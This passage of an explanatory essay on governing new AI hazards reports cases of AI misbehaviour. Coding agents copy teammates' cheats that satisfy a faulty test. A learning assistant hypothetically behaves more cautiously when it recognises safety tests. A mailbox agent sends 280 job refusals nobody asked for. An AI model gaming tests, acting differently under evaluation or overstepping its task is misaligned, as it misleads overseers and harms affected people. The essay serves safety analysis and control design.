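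Zhu instead proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, which show every edit. Zhu checked one in full and found that it showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left out or obscured two. Anthropic published no marked-up copy for its largest revision, the move to version 3, and its account of that revision failed to identify 58 of 86 material changes. A marked-up copy can still bury an important edit among hundreds of trivial ones, so readers need the list as well. At the hospital, patients would learn far more from "pharmacist approval no longer required for insulin advice" than from "we have made our review process more flexible".

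## What happens when a new setting brings a new kind of hazard?

A hospital can report every change honestly, follow its rule exactly, and still miss a hazard. As with the patient in crisis, tightening the existing controls does not address a hazard that none of them covers.

Case-by-case reassessment can also miss a new kind of hazard if the assessor only updates the numbers on last year's list. The updated list may have a new date and signature, and every estimate on it may be right, but it will still omit the new hazard. Assessors are tempted to reuse the list because it's quick and most of the entries usually still apply. American nuclear operators have to consider separately whether a change makes a different type of accident possible, but this helps only if someone can think of the accident.

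An AI system can also create a new hazard when nobody has changed it or decided to use it differently.

### An assistant that takes on work nobody gave it

In one of Schnurr's examples, the provider of a general-purpose chat system adds external tools and the ability to plan, and organisations connect it to their internal information systems. The system may then contribute to work that the AI Act treats as high-risk, even though no one deployed it for that purpose.

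Suppose a manager asks such an agent to clear a shared mailbox by Friday, and the mailbox contains 300 job applications. The agent ranks them, forwards 20 to the manager and sends refusals to the other 280 applicants. The company had tested the system for wrong answers and leaked data, but stricter versions of those tests wouldn't have prevented the refusals. Reassessing the system might have prevented them, but nothing prompted the company to do so.

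In Schnurr's view, the Act's rule for companies that change a system's purpose is poorly suited to an agent whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour rather than from a deliberate choice. A general-purpose system also has no original conformity assessment for an assessor to use as a baseline.

A deployment can move into high-risk use gradually. Schnurr describes university staff who use a chat system to write exam questions and sample solutions but mark the answers by hand, and finds it unclear whether this already counts as high-risk use in education. If the system could also open the folder of students' answers, a lecturer's request for "help with the marking" might be enough to make the use clearly high-risk.

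The most practical trigger is probably when someone gives the agent more access. Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations first ask whether the task needs the access, and then consider every action it could enable. Listing every action is unrealistic for a mailbox that might contain anything, but a manager can quickly decide whether the agent should be able to send messages outside the company. If the answer had been no, the 280 refusals would have remained unsent drafts.

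### An approved update that weakens another system

Schnurr's surgical example has four AI systems from different vendors, each assessed separately. Before an operation, System A estimates the patient's risk of death or major complications. System B uses that estimate when suggesting an anaesthetic dose. On the ward, System C monitors patients for signs that they are getting worse, with a tighter alert threshold for those System A rated high-risk. System D helps allocate beds, partly using System C's output.

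System A's vendor then retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But Systems B and C may now receive scores outside the range their vendors validated them on.

A hypothetical example shows how an improvement could do harm. Suppose the update moves 150 elderly patients from the high-risk class to the low-risk class, and 6% of them, or nine people, get worse after surgery. System C catches 90% of such cases at the tight threshold and 70% at the loose one, so the update raises the average number of missed cases from 0.9 to 2.7. System D may also move some of those patients out of intensive care too early because System C's output looks reassuring.

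Nobody broke a rule here. A blanket escalation rule might not apply to an update that the vendor had planned, and if it did, it would probably require more tests of System A's accuracy, which the update had improved. Those tests would be reassuring, and so would a reassessment of System A alone. Only the hospital can easily see all four systems, so it would have to run System C on the new scores before accepting the update. Schnurr leaves open how the law should divide responsibility in such a chain.

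### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies of one model can also behave differently together than alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

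When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings.

A company that tested single agents might decide to cut the 7% rate tenfold, to 0.7%. If 256 agents then worked side by side and each had that chance of cheating independently, the probability of at least one cheat would be:

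1 − (1 − 0.007)^256 ≈ 0.83

One accepted cheat can be enough. With one in the record instead of none, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for the model that Vaid used most, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. (The starting figure is higher than 7% partly because telling agents that code which passes the visible tests is accepted makes them more likely to cheat.)

Stricter checking of each submission didn't solve the problem either. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the record marked nearly all of the cheats as rejected. A better reviewer could hardly have helped, because this one already rejected almost every cheat.

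Other controls did more. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30% were cheating after three further rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. Timing mattered in the smaller teams, where 20% of warned agents copied a cheat with no label but 82% copied one that the record had already accepted. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and studying whether it helps to remove rejected cheats from the record. A company that tests its agents one at a time has little reason to consider either control.

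The effect varied by model and by problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

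Evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to influence.

### A system that keeps learning

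Vaid's agents changed their behaviour even though the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stayed the same. If the weights also change during use, people are no longer using the system that evaluators approved.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' corrections and becomes less safe without any attacker involved. It gets better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. It gradually learns to refuse less because other users object to its refusals, most of them with good reason. It may also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than elsewhere.

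If an assistant looks up notes from an earlier conversation, staff can delete a harmful note. But if a model learns by updating its weights, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from those weights. Ordinary learning could also overwrite safety training, because both change the same weights.

Fixed rules and case-by-case reassessment both need a definite moment to act, and continuous learning doesn't provide one. The Initiative suggests detailed logs of what the system has learned, along with drift bounds, which limit how far a system may move from its evaluated state before someone has to evaluate it again. A drift bound works best for behaviour that someone already measures. If the company tracks how often the assistant refuses harmful requests, it will notice a fall in refusals but not a new habit that none of its tests cover. A bound on the weights would cover everything,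 but a small change in weights can sometimes change behaviour a lot. Testing more often also has a drawback, since the system may learn from the tests.

In January 2026, the Initiative wrote that continual learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale and that none of its proposed remedies was fully developed.

### Did freeways bring Waymo a new hazard?

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The restriction covers every Waymo car, regardless of its record, but only on freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then stopped freeway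 rides in its other markets too.

Much of the change looks like one of degree. City streets have closed lanes and road workers too, and a car that misreads a row of cones makes the same mistake in both places. Speed makes the mistake more dangerous. A car at 65 miles per hour carries nearly seven times as much energy as one at 25:

(65 / 25)² ≈ 6.8

Other differences are closer to a change in kind. On a city street, a self-driving car that can't interpret a situation can often stop or turn onto another street. On a freeway, stopping in a lane is itself dangerous, and the next exit may be miles away. A rolling police traffic break, in which officers hold back several lanes of moving cars, has no close equivalent on a residential street.

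Strictly, the answer depends on whether Waymo's earlier analysis included these situations, which outsiders can't tell. But by November, closed freeway lanes were a known hazard. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after its cars entered highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The DMV also pointed to restrictions and corrective actions that had followed similar incidents in May. The main problem in the autumn was therefore that a control didn't work well enough.

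*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a federal recall notice that lists at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, and the notice dates the three Route 101 entries to a few days later. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates them to the day before the update. If that is right, they wouldn't show whether the update worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced a further recall for closed lanes on 20 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

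The DMV could act without deciding whether freeways had made an existing hazard worse or created a new kind. Its ban keeps Waymo cars from entering closed freeway lanes and also protects against any other freeway hazards that nobody has found yet. The ban is much narrower than raising every requirement by one level, which would also have affected city driving. The DMV will lift it once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, so the ban works like a step-up that lasts until a reassessment.

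Under the ban, some passengers will presumably make the same freeway trips with human drivers. If Waymo is right that its cars cause fewer injuries than comparable human drivers, a few of those passengers may get hurt in crashes that nobody attributes to the ban.

### Asking how control could fail

Safety engineers have methods for finding hazards that aren't on any existing list. One of these, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), begins with the losses an organisation can't accept, such as a patient's death. Analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls the process, which commands each controller gives and what feedback it receives. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe and what could cause that.

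This table applies the method to one action in Schnurr's surgical example, System C's alert to ward staff.

| How the action could be unsafe | What it might look like on the ward |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | A patient moves to the low-risk class, and a worsening pulse no longer crosses the threshold |
| It happens when not needed | Nurses get so many false alerts that they begin to ignore them |
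| It happens at the wrong time | The alert comes after the patient has left intensive care |
| It stops too soon | One normal reading cancels the alert while the patient is still getting worse |

For the first row, analysts would ask why System C might set the wrong threshold. One answer is that it relies on System A's score and receives no signal when the meaning of that score changes. Analysts can identify the hazard this way even though every system works as its vendor designed it.

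Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent used inside a fictional but typical AI company. They identified three controllers: the safety team, the software engineers and the agent itself. One unsafe action was ordering the agent's shutdown too late. The safety team might take too long to approve the order, or an alert might sit in a queue. More thorough testing of the model would not reveal either problem.

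They also used functional resonance analysis, a related method for finding how ordinary variation can add up to an accident. With it they identified what they call a "model swap discontinuity", which occurs when a company upgrades its agent and the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitors are still set up for the old model. They also found that several safeguards can weaken together over months. Staff under pressure to work faster may reduce safety through decisions that can each be reasonable, such as granting exceptions, removing alerts that rarely find anything and leaving the number of reviewers unchanged as the agent writes more code.

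The results of these methods depend on who uses them, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same material. They worked from public documents, so they couldn't confirm that any of the hazards they found occurs in practice, and they didn't rank them by likelihood or severity. Functional resonance analysis also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it isn't designed for an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. STPA seems most useful as a disciplined way to generate questions, which an organisation then has to answer from its own records.

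### Learning from incidents and small releases

An organisation can also release a system in stages and watch for problems. Waymo, for example, tests first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Police1 reported that the company began its Phoenix service in 2020 and added highways years later.

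Small stages are poor at finding rare hazards. If a hazard occurs with probability p each time someone uses a system, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a hazard occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a pilot with 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A pilot with 30,000 has a 95% chance, but it would also produce three cases on average. Staged release is therefore a reasonable way to look for mild hazards, but if a hazard could be fatal, the pilot needs extra protection.

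A pilot reveals only the hazards that exist under its own deployment conditions. Waymo would learn little about freeway closures from driving on city streets, no matter how much it drove. A trial with one coding agent can't show whether cheating spreads between agents, so a company that plans to use 256 agents needs a pilot stage in which several agents can see one another's work.

Incident data can reveal a hazard that nobody anticipated, and it can show that a remedy has failed. US regulators are investigating whether a Waymo software update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing lights, because most of the violations occurred after the company installed the update. But someone has to notice an incident and connect it to the system. A car in a construction zone is easy to notice, but an applicant who gets a polite refusal may never learn that an agent sent it.

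### Limits that work without a named hazard

The best case for a blanket response to new hazards is that some uniform limits can contain harm whatever causes it. They differ from a rule that makes every existing control stricter, because they restrict what the system can do at all. A rough upper limit on the harm is:

harm ≤ actions per hour × hours until someone stops the system × worst harm per action

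Suppose an agent can send 600 messages an hour and staff need half an hour to notice a problem, which is roughly the monitoring delay that Carlucci and colleagues considered. The agent could send 300 harmful messages before anyone stopped it. A cap of 20 messages an hour would reduce that to 10. The calculation requires no estimate of how likely the problem is, and the result is the same whether the messages contain insults, fraud or leaked data.

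Stix and colleagues apply similar reasoning to permissions. They focus on a system's surroundings because researchers still understand too little about how its abilities and tendencies could lead to a loss of control. Among other measures, they recommend the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. If the mailbox agent only needs to sort messages, for example, it would not get permission to send them.

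California has adopted a limit of this kind for driverless cars. Emergency officials can direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The officials need a public safety reason, but they don't have to predict how a driverless car would behave near a burning building.

Limits can also protect people while a reassessment is under way. Carlucci and colleagues propose that when a model's abilities or autonomy outgrow its safeguards, the company must either improve the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. For example, a company could give an upgraded agent only read access until staff have adjusted the monitors. But someone needs the authority to impose that restriction. In the published frameworks and other public documents they examined, Carlucci and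 colleagues found a named role that could expand a deployment but none that could reduce it.

Such limits slow down harmless work, since a person would have to approve hundreds of routine messages to prevent one bad batch. They also fail to prevent some harms. A cap on the number of actions offers little protection if a single action can delete a company's only backup, and the cheating in Vaid's teams spread through a record that the agents needed for their work. Organisations will also want to relax a limit once a system seems reliable, and doing so can create a new hazard, as Boeing's expansion of MCAS did on the 737 MAX.
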